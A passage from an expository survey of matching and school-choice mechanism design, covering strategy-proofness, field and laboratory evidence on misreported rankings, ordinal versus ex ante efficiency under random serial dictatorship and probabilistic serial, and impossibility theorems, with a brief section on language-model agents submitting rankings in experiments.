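While one participant's information changes, the other's utilities can jump to anything consistent with his ranking, because his honesty isn't being tested in that step. Then the two swap roles. After a few steps, both participants' intensities may be completely different, even though each incentive condition involved only a small nudge. With three outcomes, Carroll links the same start and finish by three routes. One nudges a up and b down, another nudges b up and c down, and the third nudges c up and a down. The chance of a must therefore change at least as much as b's, b's at least as much as c's, and c's at least as much as a's. So the three changes are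 equal, and since the chances add up to 1, each change is zero, which means the lottery can't respond to intensities.

This fails when people are indifferent between outcomes, because raising one of two tied outcomes even slightly changes the ranking. Such ties are common in matching, where an outcome is a complete assignment and a student who cares only about her own seat is indifferent among all the assignments that give it to her. Carroll shows by example that the theorem itself fails with ties. If one participant's choice between two lotteries makes no difference to the others, they have no reason to distort information that might influence it, and the organiser can safely let his choice depend on how strong his preferences are.

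To cover matching, Carroll drops the assumption that people maximise expected utility, which experiments often contradict. In a strategy-proof mechanism based on rankings, honest reporting is safe for anyone who prefers a stochastically dominant lottery, even if she doesn't weigh probabilities as expected utility does. If the organiser wants honesty to be best for all such people, under interdependence and for any beliefs about what the others know, rankings again suffice, with or without ties. The proof mixes the lotteries with a large chance of some middling outcome, so that a person who gives very little weight to bad outcomes cares mainly about her chance of something better than the middling one. Varying which outcome in her ranking is the middling one recovers the conditions for stochastic dominance one by one.

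This is a strong robustness requirement. The proof for matching relies on people who distort probabilities severely, and Carroll leaves open whether the result holds for people who come close to maximising expected utility. Carroll treats the theorems as a justification for rankings if the organiser wants this much robustness, and otherwise as a warning that she may lose something by using them.

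Ehlers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by restricting the mechanism instead of enlarging the uncertainty. They require that a small change in reported utilities cause only a small change in the lottery when the ranking stays the same, with the same standard of "small" for all reports. Every strategy-proof voting rule that meets this condition ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. For matching, the result also requires non-bossiness.

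In the proof, a strategy-proof and continuous mechanism must treat (4, 1, 0) and (0.004, 0.001, 0) alike, since they represent the same preferences. The same goes for (3, 2, 0) and (0.003, 0.002, 0). But the two scaled-down reports are almost identical, so they must lead to almost the same lottery. Scaling down further removes any remaining difference, so (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) must lead to the same lottery.

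The unit of utility is arbitrary, and those two reports look close only because the numbers are small. An organiser can avoid this problem by having everyone score their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and on that scale the rule based on θ is smooth. It would be odd to give up information about how strong preferences are for a condition that depends on the choice of unit, so the uncertainty Carroll describes is the better reason for relying on rankings.

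### Families who do not strategise

Strategy-proofness also has a fairness argument behind it, which influenced policy in Boston. The city assigned school places by immediate acceptance (IA) until its School Committee voted in July 2005 to replace it with deferred acceptance (DA). Under IA, a group of parents in the city's West Zone met to share information about which schools were in heavy demand, and advised members to consider this when picking a first or second choice. School officials argued that a strategy-proof procedure would be fairer because it would reduce the harm to parents who did not strategise, or did so badly.

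In the market of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana is worse off under IA than under DA if only Ben strategises. Her honest list gets her East under IA and North under DA. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez generalised this in their 2008 paper, *Leveling the Playing Field*. When some families are always truthful and the others respond optimally, IA works as if the truthful families had lost priority to the strategic ones at every school but their first choice. In their best equilibrium under IA, the strategic families do at least as well as under DA.

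The example also shows that IA can benefit some truthful families. Cleo, who was as honest as Ana, gains from Ana's loss and gets North under IA, while Ben gets South either way. Switching to DA therefore protects families from doing badly because they ranked schools honestly, but it gives some honest families a worse school.

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a school district can tell every family to list schools in their true order. Under IA, good advice depends on what everyone else will submit, including the other families who get the advice. The organiser also needs honest rankings because, as Che and colleagues point out, she can't count on an efficient or stable assignment if she computes it from false preferences. Getting honest rankings still depends on families believing the advice. *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* reports that 19.5% of the applicants' lists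 that could be checked ranked an unfunded place above the same place with funding.

Some Boston parents objected to the change. One told the School Committee at a public hearing that it would take away what little power parents had to set priorities, and complained that officials treated strategising as something dirty. The objection has merit because a family can show under IA that it really wants a less popular school by ranking it first, and DA gives it no way to do so. The leader of the West Zone group suggested keeping the old procedure and having staff warn families about risky lists.

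Wharton's students gave evidence for both sides. In Budish and Kessler's surveys, they agreed much more strongly that they had to think strategically under the old auction than under the new mechanism. In a school-wide survey, women rated the auction 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it 4.95. The experiment found no such gap for the new mechanism. But students felt they had less control over their schedules under the new mechanism and found it harder to understand. Wharton responded by showing them the final prices, so they could see why they had missed a course.

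The parents objected to losing a way to express how strong their preferences were, and the officials objected to families having to outguess each other. A mechanism can sometimes address both complaints. At the end of the paper, Carroll describes four people who all rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d, which the organiser already knows. Using rankings alone, the organiser can do little but give everyone an equal chance of each object. Instead, she proposes that the first two people draw lots for a and d and the other two for b and c, and she goes ahead only if all four prefer this to equal chances.

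Nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, whatever the others do. If the first two have utilities (10, 2, 1, 0), the proposal raises their expected utility from 3.25 to 5, and if the other two have utilities (10, 9, 8, 0), it raises theirs from 6.75 to 8.5. But the organiser has to know everyone's ranking in advance and guess which people would like which gamble. If she gives them the wrong gambles, they vote the proposal down and get equal chances.

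## Whether participants report truthfully in strategy-proof mechanisms

In a strategy-proof mechanism, no participant can do better by misreporting, but people may not notice this, or may not believe it when told. Economists have found many untruthful rankings both in laboratory experiments and in real admissions systems.

### Experiments with known preferences

In a typical experiment, researchers invent some schools, tell each participant how much money they would receive for a place at each one, and ask for a ranking. The payments fix the true ranking, so any other ranking is a misreport. When Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez did this in 2006, between 55% and 72% of participants ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance (DA), depending on how the researchers set the preferences. Later experiments have produced figures from 16% to over 90%, but have consistently found less misreporting under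 DA than under immediate acceptance (IA).

Nearly all the participants in earlier experiments were students. For *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, along with 216 students. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools, and participants earned £55 for a seat at their most preferred school and £2 for one at their least preferred. Everyone could see how many seats each school had, how many rivals had higher priority there, and how many had it as their first choice. As in real school choice, they submitted only one ranking and could not learn from the result.

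Under DA, 26% of the parents and 22% of the students ranked truthfully. Most parents understood the rules, since 88% passed a quiz on them within ten minutes. Other parents faced one of two mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) starts from DA and sets aside priorities that hold other students back without helping the student who has them. The rank-minimising mechanism ignores priorities and places students as high on their lists as possible, on average. Truthful ranking was 29% under EADA and 23% under the rank-minimising mechanism, so in this experiment strategy-proofness did not make truthful ranking more common.

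People also go wrong in simpler games. In one of Li's 2017 experiments, four people competed for four cash prizes of up to $1.25 under a serial dictatorship. Each got a random priority score from 1 to 10 and then ranked the prizes. They only had to list the prizes from largest to smallest, yet 29% of the lists were wrong. According to *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, which reanalyses the data, a wrong list cost 21 cents on average in a game that paid about 64 cents a round.

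### Rankings that hardly anyone could mean

Real applicants' preferences are private, so researchers look for rankings that almost nobody could sincerely hold. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have used a version of DA since 2014, and applicants rank a programme with a scholarship and the same programme without one as separate options. The scholarships are prestigious and come with no conditions, and the programmes never see the lists. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered a funded one. They found misreports in 137 of them. The funded place was missing from 68 lists and ranked below the unfunded one in 73, and four lists did both. The organisers had told applicants in every email to rank truthfully, and there was no limit on the length of a list.

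Hungary assigns about 100,000 college applicants a year through a similar system, and applicants can add the tuition-free version of a programme to their list at no extra cost. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants passed up this chance of a tuition waiver.

American medical graduates have no such pairs of options to rank, so the evidence there comes from surveys. Alex Rees-Jones asked 579 graduating medical students about the lists they had submitted to the national residency match. Of these, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference, and 5% gave strategic reasons. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63% of 140 third-year students at one medical school said their perceived competitiveness would influence their list at least moderately. Surveys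 probably understate the problem. Of 53 Israeli applicants who had misranked funding and later answered a telephone survey, only 29 admitted it.

Most misreports turn out to be harmless:

| Setting | Lists with a detected misreport | Misreports that cost the person something | Loss when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents under DA, laboratory | 74% | 18% | 2.4 places down the true ranking |
| Israeli psychology programmes | 19% | 2–8% | At least $2,050 a year |
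| Hungarian colleges | 11% | 12–19% | $6,600 on average |

In Israel, 3 of 130 applicants lost a scholarship if they would honestly have ranked the funded place just above the unfunded one, and up to 10 did if they would have ranked it first. In Hungary, the figures imply that between 1.4% and 2.1% of all applicants lost a waiver they could have had.

A student's list can't change her menu of available schools, so a misreport hurts her only when it ranks one available school above a better available one. Under DA, only East is open to Cleo when Ana and Ben are truthful, so she gets it whatever complete ranking she submits. Ben does worse only if he lists East above South.

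### Why people misreport

People misreport more when their chances look poor. In Israel, applicants whom no programme had ranked were more than twice as likely as others to misrank a programme's funded and unfunded places. They may have understood the rules less well or seen little hope of a scholarship. Li's data help to separate these explanations because the experimenter assigned priorities at random. Each extra point of priority lowered the chance of a misreport by about four percentage points.

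Hungarian college admissions provide a test with much higher stakes. In 2012, the government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business, law and social sciences, and left most other fields largely unchanged. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018) found in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that misreports in the affected fields more than quadrupled. Even within a single applicant's list, misreports were more common for programmes where waivers were harder to get.

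Perhaps applicants think the mistake is harmless. Someone who is sure she won't get a waiver sees no point in asking for one, and if she's right, she loses nothing by not asking. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites similar evidence from Chile, where college applicants leave out programmes they have little chance of entering even when their lists have room. But people are too sure they will be rejected. Hungarian applicants who passed up a waiver lost roughly $800 to $1,200 each on average, including the many who lost nothing, and gained nothing in return.

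Other people misunderstand the rules and think that an ambitious first choice will hurt their chances elsewhere, as it can under IA. In a survey after the 2014 Israeli match, 18% of respondents said that ranking programmes more likely to admit them gave a strategic advantage, though most of them couldn't explain why. In the telephone survey a year later, the most common reasons for misranking funding were that the chances were slim and that it would improve the odds of admission. The first reason fits the belief that the mistake is harmless, and the second is a misunderstanding of the rules.

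A third possibility is that these untruthful rankings aren't mistakes, because people dislike getting something low on their own list. Suppose a student values school A at 10 and school B at 8, is certain to get B if A rejects her, and loses 1 to disappointment if she gets the school she ranked second. If she has a 5% chance at A, ranking truthfully gives her 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.15, while putting B first gives her 8. Ranking truthfully is better only if her chance at A is above one third.

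Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, used real goods, including a backpack, a water bottle and a packet of pens, to test whether how people rank a good affects how much they value receiving it. They measured how much each participant would pay for each item, ran random serial dictatorship, and then measured how much the participant would pay for the item received. On average, people who got their first choice valued it at $2.87 more than before, and people who got their fifth choice valued it at $0.69 less. Only about 40% had ranked the goods in line with their original valuations. The effect on valuations was much weaker under immediate acceptance (IA), where people valued their first choice at only about $0.60 more than before.

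The three explanations are hard to tell apart from rankings alone because all of them predict that people will avoid competitive options. The Hungarian results therefore fit each one. Vincent Meisner has proved that if people care about the rank of what they get, any ranking can be optimal for some beliefs about the odds. A repeated valuation like Kloosterman and Troyan's gives more direct evidence of disappointment, and people's stated reasons give some evidence of misunderstanding. Kloosterman and Troyan also describe an experiment on four versions of DA. A model of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, predicted which versions would produce more honesty, but people misreported much more than it predicted. All three causes probably contribute to misreporting.

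Cognitive ability has a less consistent effect. Earlier laboratory studies found that people with lower cognitive scores misreport more. Freer and colleagues, however, found that people who did better on a pattern-recognition test were less truthful. Students in their experiment were also more careless than parents. Under DA, 33% of students with guaranteed access to their favourite school failed to rank it first, compared with 4% of parents with the same guarantee.

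### Remedies

Explaining the mechanism better may not stop participants from misreporting. The Israeli organisers had already tried hard to explain theirs. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek recruited medical students who had just been through the American residency match, which provides extensive tutorials, and many still misreported in a similar game.

Changing the procedure has worked better. Li had other groups play the same prize game, but called people in order of priority and let each one pick from the remaining prizes. With lists, 36% of rounds ended in a different outcome than honest play would have produced. With picking in turn, which makes the game obviously strategy-proof, only about 7% did. This doesn't show which cause was responsible, because picking in turn removes both the need to understand the mechanism and the possibility of rejection. Picking in turn also can't be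 a general fix for DA, which has no obviously strategy-proof version for most sets of priorities.

Another approach is to tell students that their own list can't affect their menu, the set of schools available to them. In a later experiment by Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas (2024), many participants learned to work through DA's steps without understanding why truthful ranking is best. The menu description conveyed this much better than other descriptions. It had a small average effect on the rankings participants submitted, although those who understood the point well were truthful at very high rates.

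Telling participants their chances may also help them report truthfully. In Mexico City, high schools admit students in order of their test scores, and families submit their lists before they know the scores. When researchers told students how well they could expect to do, students who had underestimated themselves listed more academic schools and were more likely to get into one. The researchers thought these students' preferences changed because they learned about their own ability. Hassidim and colleagues think it more plausible that pessimistic students had already wanted these schools but left them off their lists.

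### Language models as applicants

People may soon leave some of these decisions to AI systems. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places. They gave each model the full preferences of both sides, which makes it easiest to find a profitable lie. They ran every combination of model, mechanism, preference set (five in all) and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries) 100 times.

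Under RSD, 99% to 100% of reports were truthful. In two markets that closely matched an earlier experiment with people, the models reported truthfully 95% of the time under DA and 87% under EADA, compared with about 55% and 70% for the people. The models often misreported under IA, and in several markets those that did usually got a place at least as good as they would have by reporting truthfully. Although top trading cycles is strategy-proof, Gemini's truthful reporting rate under it was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than its rate under EADA.

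The models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy without prompting, so they may have been recalling the literature instead of working out the answer. The results also varied with the wording. GPT-5.2 was less truthful under DA, EADA and top trading cycles when the prompt described a job market. The task was also easier than the one a family's assistant would face, because each model received a finished ranking and could report honestly by copying it. A real assistant would first have to find out what the family wants.

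### Which advantages hold up

The guarantee against manipulation doesn't depend on how well people behave. No parent gained by misreporting under DA, and none could have. The experiment with parents also shows that DA is more forgiving of mistakes:

| Mechanism | Average rank of school, everyone truthful | Average rank, parents' actual lists | Parents who hurt themselves by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
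| DA | 2.72 | 2.84 | 13% |
| EADA | 2.44 | 2.74 | 27% |
| Rank-minimising | 1.66 | 2.35 | 41% |

A lower rank is better, so parents still got better schools on average under the rank-minimising mechanism, even though they used it badly. It was also the only one of the three mechanisms under which anyone gained by misreporting, and only 6% did.

The evidence gives less support to the fairness argument. Under deferred acceptance, no family can gain by outguessing the others, but some still lose by trying. In Israel, these errors were concentrated among weaker applicants. In Hungary, they were more common among applicants with lower grades and among those from better-off families. When a better-off Hungarian applicant gave up a tuition waiver by mistake, it tended to go to someone poorer. Many poorer applicants apply only for funded places, so these mistakes also increased the number of students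 who got into college.

DA's guarantee that priorities are respected also applies only to the lists people submit. By their true preferences, 14% of the parents in the experiment wanted a seat at a school that had admitted someone with lower priority.

The organiser can't assume that the rankings show applicants' true preferences. If applicants leave out schools that they expect to reject them, the lists understate demand for the most competitive schools. Where children have priority at nearby schools, the lists also overstate how much families care about distance, because families rank the local school higher partly for the better chance of admission.

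## Three meanings of efficiency when outcomes are lotteries

Suppose now that everyone ranks truthfully, so the organiser knows the true rankings. Whether a lottery over places is efficient still depends on whether one judges it before or after the draw, and on what one knows about people's utilities. Economists use three standards:

- **Ex post efficiency:** the organiser can carry out the table of chances with a lottery that only ever produces Pareto-efficient assignments.
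- **Ordinal efficiency:** no other table gives every participant either the same chances or chances that stochastically dominate them.
- **Ex ante efficiency:** given everyone's utilities, no other table raises one participant's expected utility without lowering another's.

Rankings are enough to check ex post and ordinal efficiency, but checking ex ante efficiency also requires utilities. Usage varies between papers. For example, *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) uses "ex-ante efficiency" for the ordinal notion.

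### How the standards are related

Ex ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency. If a table is not ordinally efficient, some other table dominates it. For any utilities that fit the rankings, the other table gives a higher expected utility to everyone whose chances differ between the two, and the same expected utility to everyone else. The original table therefore can't be ex ante efficient for any such utilities.

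Ordinal efficiency in turn implies ex post efficiency. Suppose a lottery sometimes produces an assignment that is not Pareto efficient. Replacing that assignment with one that Pareto dominates it would move some participants' chances from worse objects to better ones and never the reverse, so the new table would dominate the old one. An ordinally efficient table therefore never leads to an inefficient assignment, whichever lottery the organiser uses to implement it.

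Neither implication works in reverse. The example of the three students who all rank a, b, c shows that an ordinally efficient table need not be ex ante efficient. When everyone has the same ranking, every table is ordinally efficient, because raising one person's chance of a top-k object must lower someone else's. Yet with utilities of (4, 1, 0) for two students and (3, 2, 0) for the third, equal chances gave each student an expected utility of 5/3, while another table gave each of them 2.

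Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with three or fewer participants, every ex post efficient table is also ordinally efficient. With four or more, an ex post efficient table may not be ordinally efficient.

### Four people and four rooms

In their example, Gil and Hana rank four rooms in the order a, b, c, d, while Ivo and Jana rank them b, a, d, c. Everyone prefers both a and b to c and d, but the two pairs disagree about which of a and b is better and which of c and d is better.

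Under random serial dictatorship (RSD), Gil is equally likely to have each place in the order:

- **First:** he takes a.
- **Second:** if Hana chose first, which happens one time in three, she took a and he gets b. Otherwise Ivo or Jana took b, and he gets a.
- **Third:** a and b have gone, so he takes c.
- **Last:** if Hana chose third, which again happens one time in three, she took c and he gets d. Otherwise Ivo or Jana took d, and he gets c.

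His chance of a is therefore 1/4 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 5/12, and his chance of b is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. His chances of c and d are also 5/12 and 1/12. The same reasoning gives everyone else's chances:

| RSD | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil, Hana | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Ivo, Jana | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

Under the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS), each room is like a cake, and everyone eats at one cake per hour for one hour. Gil and Hana start on a, while Ivo and Jana start on b, so both cakes run out after half an hour. Gil and Hana would choose b next, but it is gone, so they move to c. Ivo and Jana likewise skip a and move to d. Both c and d run out at the end of the hour.

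| PS | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil, Hana | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ivo, Jana | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The organiser can carry this out with one coin toss. On heads, Gil gets a, Hana c, Ivo b and Jana d. On tails, Gil and Hana swap assignments, and so do Ivo and Jana.

Compared with RSD, PS moves 1/12 of Gil's chances from b to a and another 1/12 from d to c. If his utilities, from best room to worst, are u₁ > u₂ > u₃ > u₄, his expected utility rises by

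(u₁ − u₂)/12 + (u₃ − u₄)/12,

which is positive whatever the numbers are. The same formula holds for the other three, so all four prefer PS.

RSD doesn't achieve this improvement because it would require a trade between different draws. Gil gets b only when Hana chooses first and he chooses second. Ivo gets a only when Jana chooses first and he chooses second. These two orders never occur in the same draw, so after the draw, Gil and Ivo never have rooms they would both like to swap. But before the draw, both would gain by exchanging Gil's 1/12 chance of b for Ivo's 1/12 chance of a.

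The way the organiser draws the assignment can also matter. In an example from Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, the rankings are the same, but Gil and Jana each have even chances of a and c, and Hana and Ivo each have even chances of b and d. Two different coin tosses produce this table:

| Coin toss | Heads (Gil, Hana, Ivo, Jana) | Tails (Gil, Hana, Ivo, Jana) | Pareto efficient? |
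|---|---|---|---|
| One way | a, b, d, c | c, d, b, a | Both |
| Another way | a, d, b, c | c, b, d, a | Neither |

In the second version, Hana and Jana would want to swap rooms whichever way the coin landed. The table still counts as ex post efficient because it can be drawn so that every possible assignment is Pareto efficient, but it is not ordinally efficient. A table can be ordinally inefficient even when no bad draw is possible. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also give a five-person table that the organiser can draw in only one way. Both of its possible assignments are Pareto efficient, yet another table dominates it.

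Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, proved that when there is one object of each type, the share of preference profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient shrinks to zero as the number of objects grows. Manea also reports Parag Pathak's comparison of PS and RSD on New York City school placement data. About 50% of students had better chances under PS, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and about 6% did under RSD. For the rest, neither lottery dominated the other.

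### Why eating produces an efficient and envy-free table

Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a simple test for ordinal efficiency. Object x beats object y if someone who prefers x to y has a positive chance of getting y. A table is ordinally efficient exactly when it has no cycle, a cycle being a chain where each object beats the next and the last beats the first. The RSD table has a cycle because a beats b (Gil prefers a and might get b) and b beats a (Ivo prefers b and might get a).

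A cycle always allows an improvement. Each person in it can trade a small probability of an object they like less for an equal probability of one they like more, and each object's total probability stays the same.

Conversely, if another table dominates the current one, there must be a cycle. If a person's chance of some object falls, she must have a higher chance of something she likes better, or her new lottery would not dominate her old one. Someone else's chance of that better object must then fall, and he must have a higher chance of something he prefers to it. Each step leads to an object that beats the one before. Since there are finitely many objects, the chain eventually returns to one it has already reached.

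PS never creates a cycle. If Gil has eaten some of y although he prefers x, then x must have run out before he started on y. So an object that beats another always runs out earlier, and a cycle would need some object to run out before itself.

PS is also envy-free. Let t be the time at which the last of Gil's top k objects runs out. Gil eats only those objects until then, so his chance of getting one of them is exactly t. Nobody else can eat a total share of more than t from them, because none are left after that. This holds for every k, so Gil likes his own lottery at least as much as anyone else's, whatever his utilities. RSD doesn't guarantee this, since Ben could envy Ana in the earlier example.

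Letting people eat at different speeds, which may change over time, produces all the other ordinally efficient tables. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) describes the same tables in terms of prices. For PS, each participant draws a budget of artificial money between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and an object that runs out at time t costs 1 − t. In the four-person example, a and b cost 1/2, and c and d are free. Half the time Gil can afford a, and otherwise he takes c, which gives him the same chances as eating. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a table is ordinally efficient exactly when some set of prices and random budgets produces it. Such a table is also envy-free for all utilities exactly when everyone's budget comes from the same distribution.

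*Probabilistic assignment of objects* (Bogomolnaia and Heo, 2012) shows that PS is the only rule that satisfies envy-freeness, ordinal efficiency and bounded invariance. Other rules satisfy the first two conditions. Bounded invariance means that if a participant reorders only the objects she ranks below x, everyone's chance of getting x stays the same.

### Gaining by misreporting under PS

The probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) isn't strategy-proof, as Mennle and Seuken show with a three-person example. The first participant ranks the objects a, b, c, the second b, a, c, and the third b, c, a. If the first values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, she raises her expected utility from 7.5 to 8 by putting b first.

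Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, cite a proof that lying about one's ranking under PS can never raise anyone's expected utility by more than half. With four or more participants, switching to another ordinally efficient rule could make truth-telling safe only by giving up fairness to people with identical rankings.

The eating procedure as described doesn't tell someone who likes a and b equally which to eat, and a careless choice could use up shares that somebody else cares about. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, solve this with a network-flow algorithm that determines how to share tied objects. But they also show that when ties are allowed, no mechanism can be ordinally efficient, envy-free and even weakly strategy-proof.

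Their example has three people. One likes a and b equally and c less, another ranks a, b, c, and the third ranks a, c, b. Only one table is both ordinally efficient and envy-free, and in it the person with the tie gets b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she claims to rank a, b, c, the only such table gives her a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The lie raises her chance of getting a or b from 3/4 to 5/6, so it helps her however much she prefers them to c.

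### What a planner can certify from rankings

An ordinally efficient table may not be ex ante efficient for the participants' real utilities. McLennan (2002) proved in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem* that a table is ordinally efficient exactly when it is ex ante efficient for at least one set of utilities consistent with the rankings. For those utilities, it also maximises the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

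One direction is the implication shown earlier. With strict rankings, the no-cycle test gives a short proof of the other:

1. There are no cycles, so the planner can give every object a price such that any object that beats another costs more.
2. For each object a participant has a chance of getting, set her utility equal to its price. This respects her ranking, because the better of any two such objects beats the other.
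3. For any other object, set her utility just above that of the next object down her list that she has a chance of getting. This is still below the object's own price, because it beats that next object. If there is no such object below it, set her utility very low.
4. Now nobody values any object above its price, so no table can give a total utility higher than the sum of the prices. The original table reaches this total, because people only ever receive objects that they value at exactly their price.

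For the PS table with four rooms, the planner can price a and b at 1 and c and d at 0. Gil's utilities can then be 1 for a, 0.1 for b, 0 for c and −1 for d. The prices add up to 2, and each of the four people has an expected utility of 1/2.

*An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) extends the theorem to planners who know more or less than the full rankings. A planner might know only each person's top few choices, or might know the full rankings and also have seen people choose between some lotteries. Under technical conditions, if no other table is sure to be better for everyone given what the planner knows, the current table is efficient for some utilities she considers possible.

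A planner who knows only the rankings can therefore prove that a table is inefficient if it fails the ordinal test, because she can name another table that is better whatever the utilities are. If it passes, she usually can't prove that it is ex ante efficient. For example, when the three students who agree on the ranking all have utilities of (4, 1, 0), equal chances are ex ante efficient. If one of them has (3, 2, 0) instead, equal chances are no longer ex ante efficient, even though the rankings are the same.

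Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, propose a stricter standard. They call a table unambiguously efficient if it is efficient for every set of utilities consistent with the rankings, so the planner can be certain of its efficiency without knowing the utilities.

The PS table for the four rooms meets this standard. Each person has exactly half a chance of getting a or b, and no chance of getting their last choice. Since a and b are only two rooms, if one person's chance of getting one of them rises above half, someone else's must fall below half, and that person is worse off whatever their utilities. If everyone's chance of getting a or b stays at half, any change can only move probability from a better room to a worse one.

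Heo and colleagues prove that in an unambiguously efficient table, no two people can both have a chance of getting the same three objects. If they did, one might like the middle object almost as much as the best, while the other might like it little more than the worst, and both would gain by trading chances. So when three or more people rank the same number of objects identically, a planner who treats them equally can never be certain that the result is efficient.

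Requiring efficiency at every set of rankings also allows little randomness in who chooses first. Suppose the organiser fixes the order of a serial dictatorship except for one block of consecutive participants, whom she shuffles. She can shuffle at most two people if the outcome must always be unambiguously efficient, and at most three if it must always be ordinally efficient.

Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2014) propose a standard between these two. Under it, one table is better than another if it is ex ante efficient whenever the other is, and also for some further utilities. A planner can make this comparison without knowing the true utilities.

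The inefficiency of PS is also limited. Garg and colleagues prove that with n participants, no other table can multiply everyone's expected utility by more than ln n + 1, or about 3.3 for ten people. In the worst cases, the possible gain grows in proportion to ln n.

Apart from the definitions of ex post and ordinal efficiency, these results mostly assume that people maximise expected utility. People might instead prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better object when both are drawn. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, find that if people compare lotteries this way, there is often another table that everyone strictly prefers to the PS one. A table that is efficient and envy-free by this standard always exists, and they obtain one by extending Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market.

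## Impossibility theorems for mechanisms that see only rankings

The best-known theorem about truthful reporting is about voting. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule uses no lottery, can produce at least three outcomes and lets voters rank them in any order, it is strategy-proof only if one voter always gets their favourite outcome. Yet serial dictatorship, top trading cycles (TTC) and deferred acceptance (DA) are all strategy-proof for applicants, and none of them lets one person decide everything.

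Voters share a single outcome, while people in a matching market care only about their own object. An outcome in a matching market is a complete assignment, and Brandl, Brandt and Geist point out in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* that each person is indifferent among all the assignments that give them the same object. Three students can be assigned to three single seats in six ways. Each seat goes to Ana in two of them, and she is indifferent between those two. The voting theorem has to allow for someone who ranks one assignment first and another last, even though both give her South. Nobody in a matching market has such preferences, so the organiser has fewer lies to guard against. When Ana takes South in a serial dictatorship, two assignments remain, and Ben can choose between them because she is indifferent.

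A 1999 theorem by Svensson, cited in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Brandt, Greger and Romen, 2023), covers strategy-proof rules without lotteries. If such a rule treats all objects alike, and nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves, it must be a serial dictatorship.

Since organisers use lotteries to be fair, most theorems about matching concern people's chances.

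### Ordinal efficiency and fairness

In 2001 Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with at least four people and an equal number of objects, no mechanism is strategy-proof, is ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. Any two of the three properties are compatible. A fixed serial dictatorship lacks only equal treatment, the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) lacks only strategy-proofness, and random serial dictatorship (RSD) lacks only ordinal efficiency.

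The strength of the efficiency condition matters most, because RSD meets every condition if only ex post efficiency is required. With three people, ex post and ordinal efficiency coincide, so the conflict disappears. Requiring only weak strategy-proofness also helps, since PS satisfies it. The conflict is stronger in voting, where Brandl and colleagues proved by computer that, with at least four voters and four outcomes, even weak strategy-proofness conflicts with ordinal efficiency if voters may be indifferent between outcomes and the rule treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike.

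Equal treatment of equals applies only when two people submit identical rankings, so one might hope that another fairness condition would fit better. Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, tried two:

- **Weak envy-freeness:** nobody else's lottery stochastically dominates your own.
- **Equal division lower bound:** you like your lottery at least as much as an equal chance of every object, whatever your utilities.

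Nesterov regards weak envy-freeness as a reasonable minimum. Someone with a dominated lottery could use the rankings and the chances to show that the organiser had treated her unfairly, without proving how strong her preferences were. People get equal division when the organiser ignores their preferences. Japan ignores preferences when it assigns teachers to its schools abroad, posting each successful applicant to one of more than 80 schools.

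With four or more people, no mechanism that satisfies either condition is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient. One attractive design gives everyone an equal share of every object and lets people trade shares until no mutually beneficial trade remains. The result for equal division implies that, however the organiser arranges the trading, someone will sometimes gain by lying about their ranking.

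| Fairness condition | Strategy-proof and ex post efficient | Strategy-proof and ordinally efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more people |
| Weak envy-freeness | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more people |
| Equal division lower bound | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more people |
| Envy-freeness | Impossible with 3 or more people | Impossible with 3 or more people |

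### A proof with two sets of rankings

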